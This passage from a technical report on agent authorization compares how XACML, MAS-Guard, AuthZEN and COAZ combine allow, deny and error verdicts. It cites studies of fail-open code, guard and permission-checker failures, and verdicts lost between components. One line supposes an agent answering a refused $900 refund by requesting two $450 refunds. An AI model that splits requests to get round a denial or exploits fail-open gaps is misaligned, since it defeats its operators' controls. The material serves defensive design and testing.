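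Rissanen accepted the use case but suggested converting errors to Deny either in a last step at the top of the policy or in the enforcement point. If a low-level rule turns an error into a Deny, that Deny can travel up through several levels and decide the final result. If the rule instead passes the error up as Indeterminate, a definite result at a higher level may make it irrelevant. Engovatov disliked doing the conversion in the enforcement point because he thought enforcement points should be treated as untrusted.

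Version 3.0 has something for both of them. Deny-unless-permit is the rule that Engovatov described, and deny-overrides and permit-overrides now keep track of what a failed check could have returned:

- Indeterminate{D}: it could have been a Deny but not a Permit.
- Indeterminate{P}: it could have been a Permit but not a Deny.
- Indeterminate{DP}: it could have been either.

Some members of the working group thought the extra values too complicated for the benefit. Others argued that administrators should get the same result however they group their rules. With the split, deny-overrides works through this list and stops at the first line that applies:

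1. If any result is Deny, return Deny.
2. If any result is Indeterminate{DP}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
3. If there is an Indeterminate{D} as well as a Permit or an Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
4. If any result is Indeterminate{D}, return Indeterminate{D}.
5. If any result is Permit, return Permit.
6. If any result is Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise, return NotApplicable.

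Permit-overrides uses the same list with the roles of Permit and Deny swapped. In the example from Ni and colleagues, the results are now Permit and Indeterminate{P}, so line 5 returns Permit under either grouping.

The list is easy to get wrong, even for specialists. *XACML 3.0 Combining Algorithms* (Brossard, 2013), a reply to a question on the XACML developers' mailing list, gives tables for four of the rules. Brossard was a product manager at Axiomatics, which sells XACML software. His deny-overrides table gives two different results for combining a Deny with an Indeterminate, depending on which one is the row. Under the specification, the result is Deny in both cases.

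### The refund with one check missing

Suppose a shop runs three checks on the $900 refund. Check A, the shop's payment policy, permits the refund. Check B, a policy engine for database queries, has no rule that applies. Check C, a fraud check that can only deny, times out. The three verdicts to combine are therefore Permit, NotApplicable and Indeterminate{D}.

Under deny-overrides, nothing matches line 1 or 2. Line 3 matches because check C returned Indeterminate{D} and check A returned Permit, so the combined result is Indeterminate{DP}. This is reasonable because the outcome depends on check C. It would have been Deny if check C had refused, and Permit if it had found no fraud.

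Under permit-overrides, check A's Permit makes the combined verdict Permit, whatever check C might have returned. The decision point may even stop before it consults check C.

Many integrations use a simpler rule, in which the most restrictive verdict wins and an error counts as a Deny. Check C's timeout therefore counts as a Deny, and since that is the most restrictive verdict, the combined result is Deny.

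| Combining rule | Result | Does the refund go out? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Depends on the enforcement point |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Yes |
| First-applicable, in the order A, B, C | Permit | Yes |
| First-applicable, in the order C, A, B | Indeterminate | Depends on the enforcement point |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Yes |
| Most restrictive wins, errors count as deny | Deny | No |

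If the enforcement point stops the refund on Indeterminate, the first and last rows have the same effect on the customer. The effects differ if the failed check could only have permitted the refund. Suppose check C is a loyalty scheme that approves refunds for regular customers. Its timeout is an Indeterminate{P}, so line 5 of deny-overrides returns Permit. The simpler rule still returns Deny, and the customer loses the refund because of a check that could not have denied it.

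The split also helps with the Cedar cap on total refunds. Cedar skipped that rule when the field `refundedSoFar` was missing, as if the rule were NotApplicable. In XACML, a policy author can mark the field as required. If it is missing, the rule then returns Indeterminate{D}, and deny-overrides returns Indeterminate instead of Permit. The decision point can also name the missing field in its reply, so that the enforcement point can add it and resend the request. It must not name a field that the request already contained, because that could cause an endless loop.

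However, a decision point removes the letters before it replies, so the enforcement point receives only a plain Indeterminate. A gateway that combines replies from several decision points can't tell whether the one that failed could have refused the refund. OASIS requires a combining rule to treat an unlabelled Indeterminate as Indeterminate{DP}. A check that times out sends no label either. For the gateway to treat check C's timeout as Indeterminate{D}, somebody has to record beforehand that check C can only refuse.

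### Deny-biased and permit-biased enforcement points

The combined verdict may still be NotApplicable or Indeterminate. For these cases, XACML describes a deny-biased enforcement point, which lets an action run only on a Permit, and a permit-biased one, which stops an action only on a Deny.

If deny-overrides returns Indeterminate for the refund, a deny-biased gateway at Ruth's shop blocks it, while a permit-biased gateway at Owen's lets it through. Either gateway may first query another decision point or resubmit the request with more information.

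Bias resembles the choice between fail-closed and fail-open, but it covers silence as well as errors. A shop whose checks can only veto may want a refund to go through when the checks are silent but not when one times out. Neither bias does both, so the shop needs to handle silence and timeouts separately.

A company with several enforcement points also has to set the bias correctly on each one. It can avoid this by wrapping the whole policy in deny-unless-permit, which turns the Indeterminate in the refund example into a Deny. But the enforcement point then gets no indication that a check failed.

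### Translating before or after combining

An adapter usually sees only one vendor's replies, so it translates each reply before the gateway combines anything. This can change the result.

Suppose a company has separate engines for payments, databases and email, and combines their verdicts with deny-overrides. The table compares three ways to handle an engine that has no rule for a call.

| Tool call | "No rule" becomes deny, then combine | "No rule" becomes allow, then combine | Combine, then deny if nothing applied |
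|---|---|---|---|
| Refund that the payment engine permits | **Deny** | Allow | Allow |
| Refund that the payment engine forbids | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| File deletion that no engine covers | Deny | **Allow** | Deny |

If abstain is translated to deny, each engine blocks everything outside its scope. The database engine blocks refunds, the payment engine blocks emails, and no call runs unless all three engines permit it. If abstain is translated to allow, the file deletion runs although no engine checked it. Combining the verdicts before translating them avoids both problems because the gateway can still distinguish a refusal from a missing rule.

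Changing the combining rule doesn't fix the adapter's translation of "no rule" into a deny. Permit-overrides would let the permitted refund through, but it would also do so when the second engine had a rule against it. After the translation, the gateway can't distinguish a missing rule from an actual prohibition.

Engines that deny by default, such as Cedar, return DENY even when no policy applies. If two such engines have different scopes, then under deny-overrides each will block calls that only the other covers. An adapter can often fix this by reading the rest of the reply and treating a DENY with no determining policies and no errors as NotApplicable. As with Owen's integration, this is safe only if the shop writes its spending limits as `forbid` rules.

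Translating errors before combining verdicts can do more damage. Suppose the gateway uses permit-overrides, the payment policy refuses a refund, and the fraud check, which can only refuse, times out. If the gateway combines first, it gets a Deny and an Indeterminate{D}, and the result is Deny. If the fraud check's adapter fails open and reports the timeout as an allow, that allow overrides the refusal and the refund goes out.

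### What the formal work settles

Logicians have studied these rules closely, and each piece of work removes a particular ambiguity.

The single word "indeterminate" covers several kinds of error, so Ni and colleagues represent a decision as the set of results that are still possible. In the refund example, check A is {permit}, check B is {not applicable} and check C is {deny, not applicable}. Applying deny-overrides to each possibility gives {permit, deny}, so the answer is permit or deny, depending on check C.

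Three basic results produce eight such sets. Ni and colleagues prove that three operations on these sets are enough to write any combining table as a formula, a property called functional completeness. To build the formula, they write one term for each cell of the table and join the terms. A table for two checks has 8 × 8 = 64 cells, so a program can easily do this. They suggest that cooperating organisations could exchange custom combining rules in this form.

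They also criticised first-applicable for stopping at the first error. If the first check fails but could not have denied, and the second permits, the answer is Permit whatever the first check would have returned. But first-applicable returns Indeterminate, and still does in the 2024 draft.

A second ambiguity comes from defining the rules in English. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2011), in *The Logic of XACML*, formalised the combining rules of version 3.0 in two ways and proved that the two versions agree, which makes a modelling mistake less likely. One version writes each decision as a pair of numbers (d, p), for its deny part and its permit part. A 1 means that the part applies, ½ means that an error left it open, and 0 means that it doesn't apply. To combine several checks under deny-overrides, take the largest d and the largest p:

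- If d = 1, the result is (1, 0), a Deny.
- If d = ½ and p is at least ½, the result is (½, ½), an Indeterminate{DP}.
- Otherwise, the result is (d, p).

For the refund, check A is (0, 1), check B is (0, 0) and check C is (½, 0). The largest values are (½, 1), so the second line gives Indeterminate{DP}, as the longer list did. Permit-overrides tests p first and returns Permit because p is 1.

Ramli and colleagues say that the algebra from Ni and colleagues doesn't match the XACML standard, because it returns {permit, deny} in a case where XACML returns Indeterminate{DP}. They read {permit, deny} as a conflict between the two results. Ni and colleagues use it to mean that one of the two is correct but nobody knows which. Much of the disagreement is therefore about notation.

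The philosopher Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic of 1977 has the values true, false, neither and both, so it can represent a conflict separately. Researchers who applied it to access control used "neither" for a request that no policy covers and "both" for one that some policies permit and others deny. XACML's deny-overrides, by contrast, returns the same Deny whether the checks agreed or not. Ramli and colleagues think a conflict may be a sign of badly designed policies, and their appendix adds the value (1, 1) for it.

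Belnap's logic has no value for an error, and Ramli and colleagues show that treating an error as a conflict gives wrong answers. Their example is doubtful, because the formula they print for permit-overrides turns an ordinary Permit and Deny into a Deny. But their objection still holds for a corrected formula that turns conflicts into Permits, because a Deny combined with a crashed check would come out as a Permit, even if the crashed check could only have returned a Deny.

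According to *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013), the policy language PTaCL distinguishes between a rule that doesn't match because an attribute has a different value and one that doesn't match because the attribute is missing. Suppose a rule denies refunds to frozen accounts and allows all others. If the request doesn't include the account's status, PTaCL can return both allow and deny. *PTaCL* (2011) notes that a result with more than one decision means information is missing, though the language would need an extension to report which information.

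Crampton and Williams (2016), in *On Completeness in Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*, point out that PTaCL can express any combining table with only three operators. One swaps permit and deny, one turns "not applicable" into deny, and one permits only if both inputs permit. They also prove that XACML's standard rules can't express every table. For example, a shop may want the result to be "not applicable" when one check permits and the other returns "not applicable", so that a higher level can decide. No combination of XACML's standard rules does this, because each rule either ignores "not applicable" or converts it to permit or deny, so the shop would have to write a custom rule.

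These proofs all assume that the verdicts are already labelled correctly. They guarantee that two gateways with the same inputs and the same rule reach the same result, but they don't help if one adapter labels vendor B's DENY as a refusal and another labels it as a missing rule.

### MAS-Guard's strict ordering

Newer agent systems often use something much simpler. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, describe a framework from Oracle for systems with one or more agents. Each check reports whether it found a violation and why, and the operator's configuration maps each violation to a decision. If the decisions differ, the strictest wins:

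BLOCK > CONFIRMATION > REFLECTION > ALLOW

CONFIRMATION pauses the action until the user approves it, and REFLECTION lets the action continue but gives the agent feedback. With this ordering, the result doesn't depend on which check finishes first or how the operator groups the checks, and the framework doesn't need another language model to settle disagreements.

The ordering doesn't include abstentions or errors. MAS-Guard avoids many abstentions by running only the checks that are eligible for an event, so a database check wouldn't veto a refund. But if no check is eligible, none reports a violation, so the ordering alone would give ALLOW. For messages between agents, the operator can set a fallback for routes that the configuration doesn't list.

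A timeout has to become one of the four decisions. In the refund example, ALLOW would pay the refund without a fraud check, and BLOCK would deny it to a customer who may have done nothing wrong. CONFIRMATION is a sensible compromise if the right person is asked to confirm. In a shop's support chat, the user is the customer, who wants the $900 refund and will confirm it, so the shop would have to ask a manager instead.

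With this framework, the overall attack success rate on three agent models fell from 27–31% to 4–9%, without an unacceptable loss of performance on legitimate tasks. These figures measure the whole framework. When Kachuee and colleagues tested the contribution of each part, they varied which checks ran but kept the ordering, so the results don't show whether another combining rule would have done better.

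### Why rewrites need an order

A strict ordering can't easily include rewrites. "Reduce the refund to $500" is neither stricter nor milder than "remove the customer's name", and the shop may want both. Two rewrites of the same field can also conflict, such as when one check caps refunds at $500 and another deducts a 10% restocking fee from the $900 request.

| Order | After the first rewrite | After the second rewrite |
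|---|---|---|
| Cap, then fee | $500 | **$450** |
| Fee, then cap | $810 | **$500** |

Both checks worked correctly, and both results respect the cap. But if the gateway applies rewrites in the order they arrive, the customer's refund depends on which vendor's server responds first.

A gateway might also rerun every check after a rewrite, because the earlier verdicts were about a different call. Reapplying the cap is harmless, since a $500 refund stays at $500. But each new pass deducts another 10% fee, so a gateway that repeats the checks until nothing changes would reduce the refund to almost nothing. It is safer to apply each rewrite once in a fixed order and then run the permit and deny checks on the final call.

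Checks on amounts could return limits instead of edits. The gateway would take the smaller limit, so "at most $500" and "at most 90% of the price" combine to $500 in any order, provided 90% of the price is at least $500. The shop has to decide whether it wants that result, since deducting a 10% fee after applying the cap would give $450.

XACML can express a rewrite as an obligation attached to a Permit, but most of its combining rules don't fix the order of obligations. OASIS recommends an ordered rule, such as ordered-deny-overrides, where the order matters. The rule can also determine whether the enforcement point receives an obligation, because the decision point returns obligations only from the policies it evaluated. Under permit-overrides, the decision point can stop at the first Permit. If it evaluates the restocking policy first and stops there, the enforcement point receives the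 fee without the cap, and the shop pays $810.

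## What tests show about meaning lost between components

A combining rule assumes that every verdict keeps its meaning on the way to the rule and that every check received a full description of the call. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested these assumptions with differential testing, which gives the same input to several components that should treat it alike and compares the results. The tester doesn't need to know the right result, because a difference shows that at least one component changed something. But the method can't detect a mistake that all the components share.

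Patodiya followed answers from a tool to a model, and Shaw followed the descriptions of tool calls that a decision point receives.

### Eighteen tool results in four frameworks

Before a model reads an MCP server's reply, the official MCP software kit decodes it, and then an agent framework (a library for building agents) repackages it, once for the application's own code and again for the model. Patodiya wrote 18 fixed replies and sent each one through Python frameworks from OpenAI, LangChain, Google and Microsoft. A local stand-in captured the request each framework would have sent to the model's provider, so no model took part.

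At each stage, a program checked whether software reading the data there could still recover what it needed. The main checks covered values in the reply's structured field, the error flag, and the identity and order of rich content such as images and links. Patodiya counted a divergence when one framework kept the required information and another lost it at the same stage. Of the 13 divergences, four were in structured values, two in error flags and seven in rich content. Each test ran three times and gave the same result every time.

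OpenAI's framework failed 21 rich-content checks, but 18 of those failures came only from adding empty values for optional fields that the original reply had left out. Few programs would be affected by that. Ignoring these empty values turns the 18 failures into passes, but the total number of divergences between frameworks stays at 13 because other frameworks still lose information that Google's keeps. The six divergences in structured values and error flags matter more for verdicts. All six remain without Google's framework, the only one that passed every main check.

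The first version of Patodiya's testing program missed one of 12 planted faults, a swap of the text in two attached resources. The repaired version caught all 12 faults in a new set and raised the number of divergences found from 11 to 13.

### Where the error flag disappears

The table shows how far the `isError` flag travelled in each framework when the server had set it to true.

| Framework | Application's own data | Message prepared for the model | Request to the model's provider |
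|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| LangChain MCP Adapters | Kept, as a message status | Kept, as a message status | Not tested, no such stage |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Kept | Kept | **Lost** |
| OpenAI Agents | Kept | **Lost** | **Lost** |

Both the frameworks and the provider's interface contribute to the losses in the last column. The request format that Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks used carries a tool's output as text or typed content, which limits what the frameworks can send.

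Suppose a server refuses the $900 refund, sets the flag and adds the text "Refund failed: amount must be under $500." In OpenAI's framework, the shop's application can still test the flag, but the model receives only the text. Here the text is clear enough. If it were just "Order 118, refund, $900", nothing in the model's input would show that the refund had failed. Patodiya didn't test how models react to either message.

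The flag may already be missing when a framework receives the reply. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) provoked 21 failures on ten live MCP servers with harmless mistakes, such as calling a tool that didn't exist. Eight came back as protocol errors and ten with `isError` set. The other three looked like successes to any program that didn't read the text. The text identified a specific cause in 19 cases, but the typed fields never did. Mehan recorded the replies after the Python client had processed them, so the client may have altered some. Most of the failures were mistakes in the request and none was a refusal under a spending rule, so the study shows how these servers report errors but provides little evidence of how they report denials.

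### Deny in one field and allow in another

An MCP reply can carry the same answer twice, in a structured field for programs and as text for clients that don't read that field. In one of Patodiya's replies, the structured field contains `decision: deny` but the text contains `decision: allow`. Patodiya then ran a reader program that uses the structured field if there is one and otherwise tries to parse the text.

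| Framework and setting | What the reader returned from the message for the model |
|---|---|
| Google ADK | deny |
| OpenAI Agents, default | **allow** |
| OpenAI Agents, structured output switched on | deny |
| LangChain, default | **allow** |
| LangChain, with its documented add-on for structured output | Both values, so the reader reported an ambiguity |

In OpenAI's and LangChain's frameworks, the application's copy of the reply still contained the deny, so a shop's application could log a refusal while the model worked from an approval. The reply was artificial, and no agent acted on it. A real server that sent it would be faulty. Reporting the ambiguity is arguably the best response, because the receiver can then treat the reply as an error.

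Reading the text as a fallback gives more correct readings but can also return wrong values. Across this reply and five others, Patodiya took 96 readings with each method. A reader that used only the structured field was right 49 times and failed to find a value 45 times. With the fallback, it was right 74 times, but it returned a wrong value five times and a value where the server had sent none nine times. For verdicts, the structured-only reader may be safer, because a receiver can notice a missing verdict and hold the refund, but a wrong "allow" looks the same as a correct one.

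### One policy at four positions

In Shaw's system, Oathpost, the wrapper in the agent's code, the hook, the MCP gateway and the network proxy all query the same decision point. An operator writes the policy once and expects it to work the same way in all four.

To test this, Shaw used 180 cases from the system's own test suite and 1,360 generated ones, which varied details such as tool names, addresses and the authority behind a call. The generated cases had no expected answer, so the other three routes only had to match the wrapper on the decision, the result of every rule, any changes to the arguments and several other fields.

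| Route | Same outcome as the wrapper | Different outcome | Route could not carry the case | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 0 | **1,195** | 0 |
| Network proxy (egress) | 1,173 | 0 | **367** | 0 |
| Hook | 347 | 0 | **1,188** | 5 |

All 1,865 comparisons agreed in each of three runs, and the audit log held exactly one matching entry per call. This is good evidence that the three routes correctly translate the calls they can carry, but the test had only one decision point, so it doesn't show whether separate decision points would agree.

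### Calls that a route cannot carry

The MCP gateway and the hook could each carry fewer than a quarter of the 1,540 cases. The test set-up accounted for most of the cases they could not carry, 878 for the gateway and 857 for the hook. For example, Shaw's test program gave the gateway no rules for working out where a tool call would go. It also presented every hook call as a call to an MCP tool. The hook could have worked out a file path or web address if the program had presented some of them as calls to the coding agent's own file and web tools.

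The remaining 317 gateway cases, the remaining 331 hook cases and all 367 proxy cases come from limits of the product. None of the three routes carries the expiry time of the caller's credentials, and an ordinary web request has no field for a chain of delegation. Shaw separated the two causes by reading the source code, so a different test program might change the numbers.

A call can be allowed even when it lacks a detail that a rule needs. Suppose the shop lets its agent send payment requests only to its payment provider's address. The rule works at the proxy, which has the destination. But an MCP gateway with no destination rules sends the decision point a call without an address. In Oathpost, the destination rule then returns "not applicable", and the decision is ALLOW if no other rule blocks the call. The shop's allow-list therefore has no effect at that gateway.

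Differential testing didn't flag this because the wrapper, the gateway and the hook all gave the same result. Two cases in the test suite list that result as expected. The decision record shows that the rule didn't apply, so an operator can find the gap by reading the result of each rule, but not from the decisions alone. Shaw advises operators to check that each rule they rely on can take effect in every position they use.

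### A hook that requested no decision

In the five cases without a decision, the hook never contacted the decision point. It stopped after its own preliminary check, which relied on a wrong assumption about what the decision point would accept. The other three routes sent the same calls to the decision point and received a DENY.

The outcome depended on the setting for missing decisions. If it was fail-closed, the hook refused the call but gave a misleading reason, and the log contained no decision. If it was fail-open, the hook returned no verdict and only added one to a count of missing decisions, and the call continued to the coding agent's own permission process. Fail-open was the default, even for roles in enforce mode. Shaw tested this part on the hook alone, with a stand-in for the decision point, so the study doesn't show whether a real coding agent would have run the call.

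Vendor C's hook in the opening example also finished without output. Besides Ruth's and Owen's readings, Shaw's defect raises the possibility that the hook never sent the refund to its decision point. If so, Ruth's integration would still be safe, but Owen's would pay the refund without a check.

The 180 cases in the system's own suite didn't reveal the defect. Only the generated cases did, although they contained no expected answers.

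### Losing part of the question

Comparing what the decision point sent with what the receiver got can reveal a lost verdict. Losing part of the request is harder to notice, because the decision point still works correctly and returns a well-formed verdict, but about a different call from the one the agent will make.

Shaw planted faults in the three routes to measure how often this would go unnoticed. One fault removed the arguments from each call before it reached the decision point, which affected 217 cases. Comparing outcomes exposed the fault in 120 of them. In the other 97, the outcome stayed the same, and the test suite found the loss only by comparing the request that the decision point received with the original call. A fault that removed the destination at the proxy changed the outcome in only 46 of 131 cases.

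The reason is simple. Let q be the full call, q′ the version that reaches the decision point, and P the policy. Comparing answers reveals the loss only if

P(q) ≠ P(q′).

If the policy doesn't use the missing argument, the two answers are the same for every call, however many calls the tester tries. The loss starts to matter when somebody changes the policy:

1. A shop installs a gateway that drops the `amount` from refund requests. Its Cedar policy permits all refunds, so every test gives the same answer with or without the amount.
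2. The shop later adds a rule that forbids refunds over $500.
3. The agent requests $900. Because the amount is missing, Cedar skips the new rule and returns Allow.

The gateway's code has not changed since it passed its tests. The tester could have caught the fault then only by recording the request between the gateway and the decision point, as Shaw recommends.

Comparing requests also has limits. Shaw made 149 small changes to the code of the three routes, one at a time, and the original test cases missed 73 of them. Some of those were harmless, but one deleted the field that records whose authority an agent acts on, and only the generated cases detected it.

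Oathpost's decision point also uses differential testing while it runs. It evaluates each call with two policy engines and returns no answer if they disagree about which rules the call breaks. Shaw was able to run 343 altered versions of the engines and their shared code, and 228 of them caused such a disagreement. Five made both engines return the same wrong result because the fault was in the shared code, and only test cases with a written expected answer revealed these. Another seven affected only rewrites of a call's arguments, such as removing a field, and the live comparison does not check rewrites. If a shop relied on a rewrite to cut a refund from $900 to $500 and that rewrite was faulty, the second engine would give no warning.

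### Questions that leave out or rephrase something

Information also goes missing between components in commercial products, sometimes by design. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied permission checkers, which are language models that approve or block a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code receive the agent's tool calls but not the tools' replies. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier reply, which the checker doesn't see.

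Yang and colleagues rebuilt one such procedure and ran it with nine models. Even when the user's request specified whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the cancellations that broke that limit. When the models were also given the earlier tool replies, they approved 4%. The replies helped only because the request contained the limit. With the original requests, which left such rules out, adding tool replies did not lower the overall share of wrong approvals.

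The format of a tool call can also change a guard's verdict, even when no information is lost. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote recorded tool calls as lines of Python and as shell commands, keeping the same tools and arguments, and gave every version to guards from several developers. On one set of tasks, four of five specialised guards blocked more harmless actions in the shell version, with the share blocked rising by 21 to 47 percentage points. TS-Guard's rate rose from 7.8% to 29%. The rate hardly changed for the fifth specialised guard or for large general models such as Gemini and Claude.

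Converting the commands back to their original form necessarily removed the effect, because the guards then received the original input. An adapter that passes on every argument but changes the format could therefore cause many refusals that no policy explains.

### From constructed cases to code in use

Both main studies used constructed cases. Patodiya selected 18 replies and four frameworks, all under the November 2025 version of MCP. Microsoft's newer documentation describes a way for the application to keep the complete result. Shaw designed the system, its test suite and the planted faults, so the tests may miss problems Shaw didn't anticipate. Neither study estimates how often meaning gets lost in production.

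Code in real use contains similar faults. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and compared the checks each program should make around its calls to a language model with those it makes. In 30 of the systems, they found 146 instances of fail-open handling, where the program falls back on a default or passes a failure on as a normal result.

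One system has an optional check in which a model judges whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the request to the model fails or the reply is unreadable, the code returns an ordinary ALLOW. Two later safeguards would block the call if the check reported a failure, but they never activate because they receive the ALLOW instead. In another system, the policy engine refused an action in every test run, but the code that carries out actions never read the refusal.

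By contrast, the approval reviewer in OpenAI's Codex fails closed if it times out or returns malformed output, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents.

The 146 are weaknesses in code, and most may never cause harm. Weng and colleagues traced a possible attack route for 23 of them, and closing the fail-open gap would have narrowed the route for only one of those.

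### Comparing vendors

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have sent the same tool calls to several vendors' products and compared what the receiver must do with each verdict. The closest studies are *GatewayBench* (2026), which compares MCP gateways on capability, efficiency and resistance to attack, and *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026), which measures whether an agent's actions pass through a control at all.

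*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measures agreement between three guardrail models on the same sentences. The pairs scored between 0.30 and 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a large disagreement, but it is about how to judge the sentences rather than what the verdicts mean. Two guardrails can use the same definition of "unsafe" and still classify a sentence differently.

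The closest test is by Yang and colleagues, who studied three vendors' permission checkers. Under the original requests, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. These figures don't rank the checkers fairly because each checker judged its own agent's actions.

One of their experiments shows how merging verdicts can make a comparison misleading. They sent Claude Code's recorded requests to a stronger model, which refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage of checking. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker returns no verdict. Wrong approvals fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but in a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134. In a table that recorded only "allowed" and "blocked", the drop in wrong approvals would look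 like better judgement, because the refusals would be counted as decisions to block.

Codex's checker rates both how well the user's request authorises an action and how risky the action is. After the researchers added explicit limits to the requests, it gave 76 of 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. Someone comparing vendors would have to decide whether to count the authorisation rating or the approval as the verdict.

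A proper test would also need components built by different teams. *HGC* (2026), a design for keeping control of agents when a company changes providers, points out that two adapters from one shared implementation don't establish interoperability. It calls for tests with at least two independently developed hosts and two independently developed agent runtimes. Shaw's experiment had one author and one decision point, so it wouldn't meet that requirement.

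Just translating vendors' verdicts into a common format for testing would take a lot of work. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour of agents from 43 frameworks and needed 45 parsers because the frameworks' logs had no common format. Whoever wrote similar parsers for verdicts would also have to interpret them, for example by deciding whether a vendor's DENY with an empty policy list is a refusal or a missing rule. Two people who decided differently would get different test results for the same product.

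## Existing schemas and standards efforts

Comparing vendors would be easier if their checks already replied in a common format. Four efforts to create one are far enough along to examine in detail:

- AuthZEN covers the exchange between an enforcement point and a decision point.
- COAZ, a profile of AuthZEN, covers how an MCP tool call becomes an AuthZEN request.
- MCP interceptors would let MCP clients and servers call separate checks in a standard way.
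- Microsoft's Agent Control Specification covers the exchange between the software that runs an agent and the policies that govern it.

A shop could use all four at once. Only AuthZEN is a finished standard.

### AuthZEN's yes or no

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define how an enforcement point queries a decision point, whichever products the two are. A request names a subject, an action and a resource, and can add a context. For the $900 refund, the shop's gateway might send this:

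```
{ "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "support-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "refund", "properties": { "amount": 900 } },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "118" } }
```

If the shop's rules forbid the refund, the decision point returns HTTP status 200 with this body:

```
{ "decision": false }
```

`decision` must be true or false, and an enforcement point must not let the action go ahead on false. HTTP error codes are only for problems with the request or its processing. A request that names no resource gets a 400, a gateway that fails to authenticate gets a 401, and a fault inside the decision point produces a 500. So a 403 never means that the agent is forbidden to issue the refund, though it might with some of the gateways described earlier.

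This separates deny from error for a single request, but the standard lets the operator decide whether the gateway fails open or closed after a 500. It also has no value for abstention. The policy language is outside its scope, so a decision point with no rule about refunds must return true or false. Later versions may add to the interface but not change it, so a third value for `decision` is unlikely.

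If vendor B adopted AuthZEN, it would answer the $900 refund request with `"decision": false`, and Owen's integration would violate the standard if it paid. Both shops would therefore have to refuse the refund. However, the decision doesn't show whether a spending limit or a missing rule stopped the refund, and a gateway needs that information before it combines verdicts from several engines.

### The context field

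An AuthZEN reply can include a `context` object with reasons, obligations or a request for a stronger login. The specification leaves the object's format and meaning to implementers. One sample reply puts its explanations under `reason_admin` and `reason_user`, while another uses `reason`, so a program written to read one vendor's reasons may not find another's.

The lack of a shared format matters most when the context limits a permission. Suppose a decision point returns this:

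```
{ "decision": true,
  "context": { "max_amount": 500 } }
```

An enforcement point that can't interpret the context may reject the decision, but the standard doesn't require it to. One gateway could make the $900 payment and another could refuse it, and both would comply. XACML is stricter because an enforcement point may act on a permit only if it can carry out the attached obligations. The Access Request and Approval Profile avoids the problem by keeping the decision false until an approval takes effect.

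A gateway can reduce the risk by listing its capabilities in its request's context, which the standard mentions as a possible use. A decision point can also publish its own capabilities at a fixed web address. But the vendors would still have to agree on what `max_amount` means.

### Errors in a batch

AuthZEN does not always separate deny from error when an enforcement point sends several questions in one message. If the whole message is faulty, the decision point returns an HTTP error. But if only one question fails, the decision point returns `"decision": false` for it, the same value as a deny, and may explain the failure in the context.

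Even the standard's own samples represent the same failure in different ways. For a missing resource, one uses `"reason": "resource not found"` and another uses an `error` object with the status 404. A program that detects failures by looking for `error` would count the first as a refusal.

The enforcement point can also set `deny_on_first_deny`, which ends the batch at the first denial and counts an error as a denial. In the sample for this setting, the gateway requests decisions on three documents but gets only two results, because the decision point never evaluates the third. A log built from the replies would have no entry for that document.

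AuthZEN has some government backing. Logius, the Dutch government's IT organisation, has published a definitive version of *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*.

### How COAZ turns a tool call into a request

AuthZEN assumes that the enforcement point sends correct information, but it doesn't define how to describe a tool call. One gateway could put a refund amount under the action, another could put it in the context, and a third could leave it out. COAZ (Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN) is meant to remove this variation.

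In the February 2026 draft, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, have the MCP server publish a mapping with each tool's description. A mapping for the refund tool could look like this:

```
"x-coaz-mapping": {
  "subject":  [{ "type": "'user'", "id": "token.sub" }],
  "action":   [{ "name": "'refund'",
                 "properties": { "amount": "params.arguments.amount" } }],
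  "resource": [{ "type": "'order'", "id": "params.arguments.order" }],
  "context":  [{ "agent": "token.client_id" }]
}
```

Text in single quotes is fixed. The other values are expressions that the enforcement point fills in from the tool call (`params`) or from the caller's access token (`token`). When the agent requests the refund, the procedure is as follows:

1. The gateway, or the MCP server if there is no gateway, reads the mapping and fills in the order number, the amount, the user and the agent.
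2. It sends the resulting AuthZEN request to the decision point.
3. If the decision is true, it lets the tool run. Otherwise it returns a protocol error to the MCP client.

Some calls need more than one permission. Copying a file, for example, requires permission to read the original and write the copy. The mapping then lists both, the gateway sends them as a batch, and the tool runs only if every decision is true.

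The draft gives three outcomes their own treatment:

| What happened | Error code | Meaning of the code |
|---|---|---|
| The decision point refused | -32401 | New code for an authorization denial |
| The gateway couldn't build the request, for example because an argument was missing | -32602 | Standard code for invalid parameters |
| The gateway couldn't reach the decision point or got an invalid reply | -32603 | Standard code for an internal error |

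MCP has no code for a policy denial, so the first code lets a host application recognize one without interpreting the wording of the refusal. An outage of the decision point is harder to identify because other internal faults share its code. In a batch, AuthZEN returns false for a failed evaluation, so the gateway would report the failure to the client as a denial.

Protocol errors may never reach the model, so an agent whose $900 refund is refused with one is less likely to request two $450 refunds instead. But the model also may not receive the error when it has only left out an argument, because COAZ reports a missing argument as a protocol error if the mapping uses it. MCP, by contrast, treats invalid input as a tool error.

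### What a mapping can leave out

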